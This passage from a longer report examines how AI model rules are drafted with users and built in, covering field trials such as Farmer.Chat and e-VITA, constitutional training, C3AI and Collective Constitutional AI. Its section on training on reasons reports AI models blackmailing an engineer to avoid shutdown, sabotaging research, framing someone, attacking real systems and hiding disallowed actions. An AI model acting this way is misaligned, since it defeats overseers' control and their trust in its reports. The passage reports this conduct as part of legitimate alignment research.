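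Participants tried the assistant and commented on it. In the Japanese living lab, people talked to Nao for ten minutes about daily life and for another ten about food and the news, following instructions such as "Tell that you feel sad". They wanted longer conversations, and some said things the designers had not planned for. In the home test, the Europeans had "rather negative opinions towards the technology", although using it in front of others did not embarrass them. The five Japanese users found the coach better than they had expected. Many users disliked its questions about themselves and their preferences.

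The team responded to early problems by adding a spelling and grammar checker and a better way to match what people said to what the coach could do. These changes improved the coach's understanding of English queries by 5.81% over the standard software. According to the EU-Japan Centre, the team decided after the home test to make the coach more of a conversational companion that users could switch on and off.

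### Farmer.Chat in Kenya

Farmer.Chat comes from Digital Green, a nonprofit that advises small farmers. The assistant uses expert-vetted documents to answer questions about crops and livestock. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe et al., 2024) reports that it opened in Kenya in October 2023 and had since received over 225,500 queries from 8,805 users. Some users were government advisers, or "lead farmers" who each support 15 to 30 others.

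User research began three months after launch. In January 2024 the team held 14 group discussions with 199 regular users of the assistant, and in April it met 20 female lead farmers. It also ran interviews and usability tests, shadowed people for six to eight hours at a time, and in August began phone surveys every two weeks. Singh and colleagues accurately call this user-centred design, since the farmers gave feedback and the team decided what to do with it.

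The team changed the assistant in response to the feedback. Many users asked only one question on each topic because they found it hard to phrase another, so in February 2024 the team added suggested follow-up questions that users could tap. At busy times, these accounted for more than 45% of interactions. The team also simplified the menus, added voice input, made tutorial videos of 20 to 30 seconds, and expanded the content to cover subjects such as crop calendars and finding buyers.

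The assistant answered about 75% of queries. Two thirds of the failures occurred because the documents lacked the information, and most of the others because the question was unrelated to farming. These failures are useful evidence of what to add to a knowledge base, and no workshop could have produced such evidence on this scale.

Signpost, a programme of the International Rescue Committee, has been more cautious about letting an assistant answer people directly. It gives information to people affected by war, disasters and displacement in nearly 30 countries, according to the committee. According to The Star's *AI could help scale humanitarian responses* (2024), local organisations vet what its chatbots tell people, to keep the information up to date and sensitive to their circumstances. Signpost's roadmap for 2025 included a risk assessment to help decide whether AI should talk to clients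 at all. An outdated answer about a border crossing could do serious harm, so a long test on clients would be difficult to justify without that assessment.

### What emerges over weeks

Some problems appear only after people have used a system for a while. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a system that advises farmers using data from sensors in their fields. At each site, the researchers observed farmers for 15 days without the system, gave them a dashboard for 15 days, and then replaced it with a WhatsApp chatbot for another 15. Farmers had mostly stopped using the dashboard by the second week, but they used the chatbot nearly every day. An afternoon's demonstration could easily have made both look successful. However, the chatbot always came last, and 15 days is too short to tell whether interest in it would also have faded.

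Users' needs can also change with the season. Farmer.Chat's users asked many more questions about pests and diseases in March and April 2024, at the height of the growing season. A group that wrote rules in October might spend its time on choosing crop varieties and never discuss what to tell a farmer whose crop is dying.

Using a feature can also change what people think of it. The young adults in Jeon and colleagues' sessions wanted a chatbot to begin with personal questions. Many of e-VITA's users, who had to answer such questions, found them uncomfortable. The two groups differ in age, country and much else, so the contrast does not prove that anyone changed their mind. It is still a good reason to let people try a rule about personal questions before they decide on it.

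People also form relationships with devices they use at home. Wagman (2025), in *A Human-Centered Approach to AI for Science and Healthcare*, studied Black older adults who used Amazon's Alexa for exercise at home. They saw it variously as a tool, an amusement, a friend or an intruder, and Wagman argues that this relationship affected their willingness to take its health advice. A specification that covers only the advice would leave out the relationship's effect.

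Finally, field trials can show how an assistant affects people who never agreed to use it. The e-VITA participants wanted an off switch partly so that the coach would not interrupt their social life, which presumably includes visitors. Farmer.Chat affects other farmers. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) surveyed 450 Kenyan users and found that 79% had shared its advice in the previous 30 days, about a third of them with more than ten people. Those people cannot ask the assistant a follow-up question and may have different soil or crops. Neither project seems to have turned such observations into rules about what the assistant should say.

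### Requests, changes and rules

The published results of e-VITA's home test contain 13 distinct requests, and Singh and colleagues list five groups of changes to Farmer.Chat. Most of these requests and changes concern the interface or the content. The sorting below is approximate, since an off switch, for example, is part of the interface but also reflects a view about when a coach should speak.

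| Project | Interface and training | Content and functions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-VITA | 5: sound and pictures, robots, choice of voice and appearance, off switch, linked devices | 5: entertainment, reminders, seasonal information, nutrition, general knowledge | 3: accurate and continuous conversation, coping with questions it cannot answer, emergencies |
| Farmer.Chat | 3: quicker retrieval with follow-up questions, simpler menus, video tutorials | 2: endorsed sources, wider coverage | 0 |
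| Total | 8 | 7 | 3 |

None of the three requests about behaviour would meet the six requirements for a usable specification. Everyone wants accurate answers, so asking for them doesn't help a developer choose between two plausible responses. The request about unanswerable questions identifies a real situation but leaves open whether the coach should admit ignorance, ask the person to rephrase or suggest somebody to call. The request about emergencies comes closest because it includes an action, contacting relatives, but it still needs a definition of an emergency and a decision about what the coach should do when someone who has fallen asks it not to contact her daughter.

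The field notes contain better raw material than these lists. Singh and colleagues found that farmers often came to trust Farmer.Chat after trying its advice on a small scale, and one lead farmer recommended it to others only once it had worked on his own farm. That practice could have become a rule:

> When a farmer is about to use a product or method for the first time, suggest trying it on a small area, unless waiting would put the crop or animal at risk.

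A reader could use this rule to choose between two answers, and it settles the conflict between caution and speed. It would also be easy to test with a few dozen questions. Farmers would have to confirm that they want it, since some may find it obvious, and an adviser would have to say which diseases need urgent action. They could have done both in the next round of group discussions.

Users' requests also conflict. In the 60 Decibels survey, 13% suggested more detailed answers and 12% suggested simpler language. A year earlier, a lead farmer had asked Singh's team not to "use a lot of mathematics in the response", because some farmers had never been to school. An answer about fertiliser almost always needs quantities, so someone has to decide how to present them. The encyclopedia editors faced a similar problem and put a summary first with the detail underneath. Farmer.Chat might do the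 same, or ask each farmer which they prefer.

Farmer.Chat has something like a specification, but farmers did not write it. Human annotators review its conversation logs and help produce model answers, which the team can use for retraining. The annotators' idea of a good answer therefore influences the assistant more directly than anything said in a group discussion. The developers also restricted it to approved documents and farming topics. Gender experts tested it with 60 questions and were satisfied with 59 of the answers. The one failure concerned gender-based violence and harassment. A woman farmer might reasonably want a rule for that case even though it falls outside agronomy.

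Signpost is more explicit about how its chatbot should behave. It attaches a set of "global rules" to every question that the chatbot sends to the language model, to keep the answers respectful, helpful and accurate. Its written criteria for a good answer also exclude political statements and require the chatbot to pass some cases to an expert. But these rules apply across the whole programme, and the local organisations' documented role is to vet information, so they have more say over facts than over the chatbot's behaviour.

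A living-lab researcher could reply that a written rule was never the aim. If older people dislike interruptions, an off switch solves the problem immediately, and each of them can decide when to use it. This defence is fair, but it works less well for emergencies or for advice that is passed on to other farms, where other people also have something at stake.

### Measured effects

Most trials of this kind measure whether people will use an assistant and whether it benefits them. *Empowering Smart Aging* says the main purpose of e-VITA's six-month trial was to evaluate "participant adherence", meaning how often people used the coach and how many gave up. The stated aims did not include measuring how closely the coach followed any agreed rules.

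The health results were mixed but encouraging. CORDIS reports that the group with the coach improved significantly compared with the control group on tests of physical performance, depression and loneliness. Scores on the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire on health-related quality of life, did not change. A second CORDIS article, *Virtual coach encourages healthy independent living*, adds that the improvements occurred in most of the study centres.

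These results are hard to attribute to the software alone. Under the trial plan, users would receive a weekly visit from a human coach, while the control group would receive only a booklet. CORDIS confirms that local carers supported the users. Weekly visits could reduce loneliness even without a robot. Wagman also concludes that human support is critical when voice assistants offer preventive health care to lower-income older adults.

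Smaller trials have similar limits. *Feasibility of a Co-Designed Personalized Cognitive Reablement Program* reports on a voice assistant for people with early dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Of 30 participants, 29 completed the 12 weeks, and those with the assistant followed its programme 70% of the time on average, above the target of 66%. But they rated its usability 56.3 out of 100 on a standard scale, where the average is about 68. In another 12-week trial, *Exploring the Feasibility of Digital Voice Assistants*, an exercise programme for older adults with obesity and diabetes scored 70.4 on the same scale. People in that trial became more active, but their quality of life did not differ significantly from the control group's.

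The first of these trials shows that co-design does not guarantee that people will find an assistant easy to use. People also stayed with the assistant despite rating it poorly, so low dropout is weak evidence that they approve of how an assistant behaves.

Abate (2025) registered a randomised trial, *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, that should soon provide better evidence on Farmer.Chat. It covers 600 Kenyan villages, half of which get help installing the app, and runs until March 2027. It measures farmers' knowledge, practices and say in decisions, with income as a secondary outcome. Until then, the main figures come from users' own reports. In the 60 Decibels survey, 96% said their farming had improved. The surveyors also compared the actions farmers reported with the advice Farmer.Chat had given them, and 49% of the actions matched completely or partly.

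Even a clear success in Kenya would not test the living-lab method, because these trials compare people who have an assistant with people who have a booklet, general advice or nothing. To find out whether a living lab leads to better behaviour, researchers would have to compare an assistant designed in a living lab with one that a competent team designed without one.

### Fixed products and short funding

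The sponsor has usually chosen the product by the time participants join a living lab. The e-VITA interviewers asked people what a virtual coach in the form of a social robot should look like and be able to do. The interviews were not about whether older people wanted a coach or would have preferred the money to go on more visits. When the European home users reacted badly, the project improved the coach and proceeded to a larger trial. Similarly, no project in Delgado and colleagues' sample let participants reject AI as a solution.

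Rainer Wieching, who coordinated e-VITA, defends the approach on practical grounds. "We learned that we could not start from the technology standpoint alone," he told CORDIS, and he credits frequent assessments by users with showing what to improve. McTear and colleagues likewise treat the poor reception as useful, since they ran the home test mainly to get criticism before the larger trial. They have a point, because getting a negative result in 20 homes costs much less than getting one in 240. But developers need time to improve the product in response, and they can replace it only if the sponsor allows that.

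e-VITA had little or no time left after its main trial. AGE Platform Europe, a network that took part in the project, says it ended in December 2023, while *Empowering Smart Aging* gives January 2024 as the end of the trial. The main trial had the most participants and the longest use, so the team had the most to learn from it, but by these dates the project had no time for another round of revision afterwards. According to CORDIS, the project spent part of its last period on a business plan. It had found early adopters and interest from rural areas short of carers, and it was moving towards the market. A buyer would get the system's features but would still have to work out from the interviews how older people wanted it to behave.

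Farmer.Chat has outlasted its first trials. According to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026), smaller, specially trained models have cut the assistant's running costs, and the organisation is building it into public advisory services and telephone networks. The Rockefeller Foundation, a funder, reports over a million installs and more than ten million queries. Farmers still pay for mobile data, and several told 60 Decibels that they could not always afford it.

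An assistant that stays in use after its trial may change models. In 2024 Farmer.Chat used a mix of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Digital Green has since replaced at least part of that mix. Satisfaction scores from 2024 cannot show whether a newer model treats farmers in the same way. Written rules with test questions could, and another organisation could also use them for a different product.

### The people who leave

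If a hundred tenants start using the association's assistant and forty give up because it keeps asking about their income, the sixty who remain may truthfully say that the questions don't bother them. A rule based on their experience would keep the questions, and the trial would look like a success.

Both main projects could have had a similar problem. McTear and colleagues excluded people who dropped out of the home test. For their first round of discussions, Singh and colleagues chose people who sent at least two queries a week, so the discussions drew on the assistant's most committed users. About 35% of users produced nearly 80% of all queries. The team did interview some infrequent users and later phoned people who had asked at least one question in the previous month, but this still left out anyone who had stopped using the assistant before then.

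Recruitment had already narrowed both groups. The e-VITA interviewees lived independently and said they regularly used smartphones and computers, and several came through the researchers' own contacts. Farmer.Chat was designed with low-literacy farmers in mind, yet 51% of the users whom 60 Decibels surveyed had been to university or a polytechnic, and only 19% named voice search among the most useful features. 60 Decibels drew its sample at random from people who had used the assistant at least once that year, so its survey is more representative than the group discussions and gives clearer evidence that low-literacy farmers are underrepresented.

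The Kenyan trial partly addresses this problem by assigning whole villages, so the researchers can follow up with farmers who never open the app. A small deployer like the tenants' association could take a simpler approach and phone the members who stopped after a week, ask what put them off, and show them the last few messages if they agree. Their objections should count when the group next revises its rules, even if none of them wants to use the assistant again.

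## Building the rules into an assistant and checking that it follows them

Once a group has agreed on its rules, someone has to build them into the assistant. In ordinary software, developers write the desired behaviour as explicit instructions, which they can verify directly. Enni and colleagues point out that with a language model, developers can only influence behaviour through a range of techniques and then examine the output.

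The encyclopedia's rule "avoid making assumptions about the reader" is a good test of these techniques because it is harder to apply than it looks. If someone asks the assistant how insulin works, an answer that opens with "If you have just been diagnosed with diabetes" breaks the rule, since the reader may be a pupil doing homework. But using the word "glucose" without explaining it also assumes that the reader knows the term, and explaining it arguably assumes that they don't.

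### Five routes from a rule to behaviour

| Route | Main cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | A few minutes of writing, and slightly more text for the model to process each time | Any deployer |
| Retrieved examples | Editors' time, and software to search the examples | A deployer with a developer |
| Output constraints | Programming | A deployer with a developer, if the model's provider supports constraints |
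| Filter | A second check on every answer, and a delay for the reader | A deployer with a developer |
| Training on a constitution | Example conversations, computing time and specialist skills, all over again for each new model | The model's maker, or a deployer that can train an openly released model |

The obvious first step is to put the rule in the system instructions. This can fail because the rule competes with other instructions and with habits from training, and many chat models have learned to be personal. The model also has to judge what counts as an assumption. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which instructions should take priority in a conflict. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither deployers nor users can override them. Tone and style are defaults, so the encyclopedia can change them, but the model may still fall back on its trained habits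 in a particular answer.

Retrieved examples give the model more definite guidance. The deployer stores questions with approved answers, and software shows the model the ones most similar to a new question. The encyclopedia's editors have already produced suitable examples, since each edited three answers before their 2026 workshop. However, the software will probably match examples by topic rather than by the rule they illustrate, so a question about insulin might bring up an answer about the pancreas that illustrates nothing about assumptions. The model might also copy an example's length instead of its restraint.

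Pairs of examples reduce this second problem. OpenAI's specification usually shows a compliant response next to one that violates the principle. In one pair, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant response supplies the plan, while the other first raises ethical questions for the user to consider. The encyclopedia could similarly store each answer before and after editing, so that the difference shows what the editor objected to.

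Constrained generation, which the encyclopedia already uses, can guarantee a set layout, such as a summary at the top. It could also block the word "you", but the sentence "Newly diagnosed patients need not worry", which assumes that the reader is a worried patient, would still get through. Constrained generation is therefore much better at enforcing a layout than at enforcing a rule about meaning.

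A filter that is a language model can take meaning into account. It reads each draft answer and either blocks it or sends it back for rewriting. Its weakness is false alarms. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers break the rule, and the filter judges good and bad answers correctly 90% of the time. It will catch 45 of the 50 bad answers, but it will also stop 95 of the 950 good ones, so about two thirds of the answers it stops will be fine. That may be tolerable if the assistant rewrites them, but not if readers get an error message. The filter must also be given the whole conversation, or it will flag answers that use something the reader has said about herself.

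Training changes the model itself, and can take surprisingly little computing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise ways to correct faults such as deception, and each training run took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents had not trained for. But these faults already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure whether a method was working. A workshop's rule has no benchmark until somebody writes one, so a small deployer may find test cases harder to obtain than computing time.

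### Critique, revision and preference

Anthropic introduced constitutional training in 2022, and its original version has two stages.

In the critique-and-revise stage, the model answers a question. The developer then shows it the answer with a principle, and asks it to criticise the answer and write a better one. If the draft about insulin opens with a diagnosis, the model might note in its critique that the question never mentioned one, and begin the revision by defining insulin. After repeating this for many questions and principles, the developer trains the model on the questions and revised answers, without the critiques, so that it learns to give the revised answers straight away.

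In the preference stage, the model writes two answers to each question. A model then compares both answers against a principle and picks the answer that fits better. These choices replace those of human raters, and the rest works as in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Both stages depend on how a model interprets the principle. If it wrongly treats defining "glucose" as an assumption about the reader, it will repeat that mistake in thousands of training examples. A longer text can prevent some of these mistakes. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss Claude's current 20,000-word constitution, which Anthropic uses in both supervised and reinforcement learning.

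### Which principles people's choices match and which models follow

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies how to choose principles for a constitution and how to check whether a trained model follows each one. According to the paper, earlier work had not measured how well models followed individual principles, even for the constitution Anthropic drafted with public input.

The researchers gathered 495 statements from sources such as Anthropic's original constitution, suggestions by members of the American public and psychological research on values, and reduced them to 185. A language model then reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between two responses. The researchers checked the results by hand and corrected the 11.5% that needed it. One principle, nearly the same as the editors' rule, favours whichever response assumes least about the user beyond what the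 conversation supports. This wording is better than the editors' because it makes clear that the assistant may use what the user has said.

To select principles, Kyrychenko and colleagues used 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen the better of two responses. A small model, Llama-3-8B, chose between the same responses using each principle in turn, and the researchers counted how often it agreed with the people. On average it agreed 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Principles about what a response should do had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than principles about what it should avoid, which would raise a rate of 55% to about 61%. Principles about behaviour also matched slightly more often than those about character traits.

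The result means that a model with a positive rule was somewhat better at picking the responses people liked. It doesn't follow that people prefer positive rules, because nobody showed them any rules.

The researchers also looked for redundant principles. If two principles lead a model to pick the same responses in many conversations, a constitution may need only one of them. The researchers linked principles with similar effects in a network, then repeated the analysis on resampled data. They kept the principles that were distinct, well connected and consistently in the same cluster. This reduced Anthropic's 58 principles to 15.

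They then trained one model on all 58 principles and another on the 15, using 11,230 conversations from a dataset about harmful requests. The shorter constitution worked about as well. On a test of resisting tricks meant to draw out harmful answers, the model with 15 principles scored 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the model with 58 and 0.45 for a baseline trained on neither. On a test of misuse, the scores were 0.69, 0.70 and 0.49.

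This is encouraging for a workshop because it suggests that a few rules may be enough. But the method selects principles without regard to who wanted them or why, and it dropped the one about assumptions. A group that used this method would at least need to approve the deletions.

To measure adherence, the researchers had all three models answer 300 new requests. For each of the 58 principles, a separate copy of Llama-3-8B decided whether the trained model's response or the baseline's fitted the principle better. A trained model that wins more than 50% of these comparisons has moved towards the principle, and one that wins fewer has moved away from it. These are some of the results, with the principles in paraphrase:

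| Principle | Wins, model trained on 58 | Wins, model trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Be the least threatening or aggressive | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Do not pose as a medical authority | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Make the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Respect the user's rights to work, education, healthcare and so on | 34.3% | 30.7% |
| Be friendly and conscientious | 25.7% | 23.3% |
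| Show ethical awareness without being condescending | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Average of all 58 | 45.5% | 45.9% |

The trained models did best on specific prohibitions and mostly did badly on broad, positive principles, which is roughly the reverse of the result for people's choices. For example, the principle about medical authority matched people's choices only 51.3% of the time but was among those the models followed best. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models apply clear rules rigidly and lack the human ability to adapt a broad principle to its context.

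A simpler explanation is that the models probably learned to be cautious in general from training conversations about harmful requests. A cautious answer is likely to be less aggressive and assume less, but also to be less friendly. The model with 15 principles supports this explanation, because it never trained on the principle about assumptions yet did at least as well on it as the model that had. The averages below 50% also weaken the idea that the models had learned their constitutions, since they mean that the judge preferred the baseline on a typical principle.

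The judge has weaknesses too. On 50 handwritten examples, it picked the intended response 90% of the time when given the relevant principle and 77.1% of the time when given principles written for other questions. The researchers explain that many of those other principles happened to apply anyway, but the judge may also have favoured whichever response was better overall. Both the judge and the trained models were small by today's standards, so the exact order of the principles may not hold for current models.

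The gap is not strong enough evidence for a workshop to rewrite every rule as a prohibition. One of the worst results was for avoiding condescension, which the researchers classed as negative and which is very close to the editors' value of not talking down to readers. A better lesson is that a rule can have popular results when a model uses it to choose between responses, yet have little effect when a developer trains on it. The group therefore has to test the two uses separately.

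Another drawback of prohibitions is that an answer can satisfy them while containing almost no information. Such an answer would satisfy the four rules, out of the encyclopedia's twelve, that begin with "avoid". A test of the rule about assumptions should therefore also check whether the answer explained how insulin works.

### Training on reasons

A developer cannot train a model on every question in which it might make an assumption, so the training has to carry over to new questions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated when this happens, though they were working on much more serious faults than a presumptuous encyclopedia answer. In fictional test scenarios, earlier Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

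The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 directly on scenarios like those in the tests. About 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptation reduced the share of tests in which it misbehaved from 22% to only 15%. They then produced new examples in which the assistant also explained its decision in terms of its ethics and values, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this material, it fell to about 1%.

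Next, they trained the model on conversations less like the tests, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best result on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, ahead of models trained directly on test-like scenarios.

Claude wrote this advice using a method similar to critique and revision. It drafted a response, then reread the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section better. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

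They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behaved admirably. In one experiment, the two together reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further experiments, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both seems to work best. They still consider direct training sensible for some narrow faults. By that logic, a developer could train a model directly not to address the reader, but teaching the reasons behind a rule would help more with the rule about assumptions, because a model can break it in many ways.

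The experiments do not fully isolate the effect of reasons. To get the reasoned examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be honest and open about uncertainty, and these instructions may have improved its answers in other ways. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully explain some results and that other companies' models may respond differently.

Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions.

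The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most direct form of training generalized poorly. But Lindsey's assessment is more recent and covers more than one family of tests. *Teaching Claude Why* is therefore evidence that reasons work better than bare examples, but weaker evidence that they work reliably. OpenAI describes a similar problem with its models, which can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

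For a workshop, this is a good argument for recording participants' reasons along with their rules. The editors' objection to crawling into the reader's head could lead to something like this:

> Do not guess who the reader is or why they are asking, because anyone may be reading and a wrong guess can seem condescending. Use what readers say about themselves. Explaining a term does not count as guessing.

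The reason helps with cases that the rule does not mention. For instance, it is as much a reason not to guess the reader's age as not to guess their health. Kutasov and colleagues did not test reasons that came from participants or reasons in a deployer's instructions, so the effect may be smaller for those. But writing the reasons down takes very little work if the organisers are already recording the discussion, and a later editor will need them even if the model does not use them.

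### Designing an adherence test

None of these routes guarantees that the assistant will follow a rule, so somebody has to check. OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a set of tests meant to cover as many statements in its specification as possible with a small number of examples. OpenAI reports that its models' compliance has improved broadly over time, though a small part of the improvement comes from measuring older models against newer policies. It does not expect full compliance, partly because the specification is usually written up to three months ahead of the models' actual behavior.

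A test with a few examples per statement can reveal neglected areas in a long document. The encyclopedia has only twelve rules, and its test needs to show how well each one works, so it should include many more questions per rule.

Those questions should be ones that nobody used to write the rule, instruct the assistant or train it. The experiments on blackmail show that a model can improve on cases like the ones it trained on and still behave badly elsewhere. Real questions from readers are best, as long as readers reveal something about themselves in some of them, because an assistant that ignores this information also misapplies the rule.

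The test also needs a baseline, in which the same model gets the same articles without the rule. For example, if 88% of answers make no assumptions with the rule and 72% make none without it, the rule raised the share by only 16 percentage points.

The editors who wrote the rule should judge some of the answers, since they know what they meant. Other editors, who have only the text, should judge the same answers. If these editors reject answers that the rule's writers accept, the text is probably missing something the writers agreed on in the workshop. Readers are also worth asking about this rule, because they are the ones who might feel patronised. None of the judges should know which version of the assistant wrote an answer.

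*C3AI* uses a model to judge answers, which allows far more of them to be checked than people could manage. It would be sensible to compare the model's judgments with the editors' on a sample before relying on it, and again when the rule changes.

### When judges disagree

Suppose the encyclopedia tests its assistant on 100 new questions, once with the rule and once without it. Two editors, Anna and Bo, independently mark whether each answer avoids assumptions about the reader.

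| Verdict | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Both say it does | 78 | 60 |
| Only Anna says it does | 10 | 12 |
| Only Bo says it does | 4 | 6 |
| Both say it does not | 8 | 22 |

With the rule, Anna accepts 88 answers and Bo accepts 82. They agree on 86 of the 100, which sounds like a lot. But both accept most answers, so they would often agree even if they marked at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is much less impressive:

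agreement expected by chance = (0.88 × 0.82) + (0.12 × 0.18) = 0.7432

kappa = (0.86 − 0.7432) ÷ (1 − 0.7432) ≈ 0.45

The encyclopedia therefore can't say exactly how often its assistant follows the rule. The figure is 78% if both editors have to accept an answer and 92% if one is enough. The effect of adding the rule is clearer, because Anna's count rises from 72 to 88 and Bo's from 66 to 82, a gain of 16 percentage points each. Bo is stricter than Anna, but he is equally strict with both versions. The sample of 100 is small, though, and a rough 95% confidence interval for Anna's gain runs from 5 to 27 points.

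The editors should then read the 14 answers from the first column on which they disagreed. Perhaps most of the ten that only Anna accepted explain basic terms such as "glucose", and Bo thinks this treats the reader as ignorant. The group should then decide whether explanations count as assumptions, and add the decision and its reason to the text. This would be better than having a third judge break the ties, which would produce a single adherence figure but leave the assistant with an ambiguous rule. The group should run the test again with new questions, because the old ones have now influenced the rule.

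## Constitutions drafted from public votes and rankings

AI companies that want the general public's views have asked about a thousand people at a time to vote on short statements or rank sample responses. Unlike the encyclopedia's four editors, who were few enough to argue over a single pronoun, these participants mostly work alone, and researchers combine their answers afterwards.

### From 1,127 statements to a constitution

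In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project trained an experimental model on a constitution based on input from the American public and compared it with a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution. Huang, Liao and colleagues, who reported the work in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), believe it was the first language model trained on principles collected from the public.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not cover race. The team also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable, but it excluded people who had never heard of an AI assistant and might still be affected by one.

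Participants used Polis, an online tool in which people vote on each other's statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They could add their own statements after voting on 30. The team supplied 21 starting statements because people in pilots without examples were often confused and proposed things outside the project's scope. Seven of these drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per person.

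The team then took five steps to turn the votes into a constitution.

1. Moderation. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand. This left 275.
2. Scoring. They gave each statement a score for how widely people of different opinions supported it.
3. Selection. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas.
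4. Merging. Three people independently combined similar statements and then settled their differences.
5. Rewording. They turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two responses, changing as little as possible.

Only some of this was clerical. For example, the team excluded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. Many assistants can now send messages, so the same proposal would raise a difficult question about privacy and trust. Huang and colleagues chose the number 95 to make the text about as long and dense as Anthropic's, so that the same training method would work on it.

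Rewording turned "AI should be respectful" into "Choose the response that is most respectful". This is nearly the rule the tenants' association started with, and wide support does not make it easier to apply to the letter about mould. Each participant had voted on a few dozen statements, but the process had no stage at which participants read and approved the finished constitution, which the researchers assembled.

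### Group-aware consensus

If a statement needed only a majority, the larger of two camps could write the whole constitution. The team therefore used a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), which multiplies the levels of support in different groups:

GAC = P(a member of group A agrees) × P(a member of group B agrees) × ...

The groups come from the votes themselves. Principal components analysis, a statistical method, places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the map into groups, and in this case it found two.

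Suppose 90% of group A and 80% of group B agree with a statement. Its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The lowest score that got into the constitution was 0.723, so this statement would just miss. The table shows how the score treats three invented statements, with the groups in the proportions that Huang and colleagues report, 708 to 386. (Those figures add up to more than the 1,002 participants, and the paper does not explain why.)

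| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | All participants who agree | GAC | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.72 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Yes |
| 100% | 30% | 75% | 0.30 | No |

The first two statements are equally popular overall, but only the one with even support across the groups is included. Three quarters of participants support the third, yet it falls far short of the cut-off. With two groups and this cut-off, a statement needs more than 72% support in each group even if the other group is unanimous, so the result is not simple majority rule.

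However, this protection covers only groups that the algorithm can find in the votes, and people who share a serious stake in one question may vote differently on everything else. If tenants facing eviction make up 5% of each of two groups, and all of them oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and passes easily. The score also depends on the number of groups. If 90% of every group agrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups but about 0.66 with four, which would be too low to pass.

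A minority can use the score to block a rule but not to get one adopted. A rule that matters a great deal to a few people fails if too many others press "pass", because a pass does not count as agreement. Minorities sometimes get what they need, but they depend on other people's goodwill. In this exercise, for example, the majority adopted a principle about being understanding and accessible to people with disabilities.

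The assistant will still face the situations that a blocked rule would have covered, and its response will then depend on the other principles and on the rest of its training, which the company controls. For example, if the two groups disagree about whether an assistant should volunteer warnings, leaving the subject out of the constitution lets the developer decide.

Klingefjord and colleagues object that any method of this kind, whether it counts votes or looks for agreement across groups, picks "the fat middle of wisdom". They think it discards what people have learned from unusual circumstances, and that people's values improve as they learn. The figures from the exercise suggest that the middle was easy to find. Huang and colleagues measured how divided people were with an index:

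polarisation = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

A statement with 80% agreeing and 5% disagreeing scores 0.25, the median. Huang and colleagues conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave. That is true of the statements they voted on, but people who agree on a broad statement can still disagree about particular responses, as the tenants did with their first rule.

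### What the public's constitution changed

About half of the concepts in the public's constitution also appear in Anthropic's. The public's puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Over half of its principles encourage a behavior, such as being friendly, whereas Anthropic's constitution focuses on what to avoid. Kyrychenko and colleagues later found that small models mostly followed broad positive principles less well than specific prohibitions, so the public's constitution may have been harder to train into a model.

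Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the example requests and the random seed, so that differences between the models would be easier to attribute to the constitutions. They also included Claude Instant 1.2, then publicly available, as a reference point.

| Test | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
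| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness or harmfulness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

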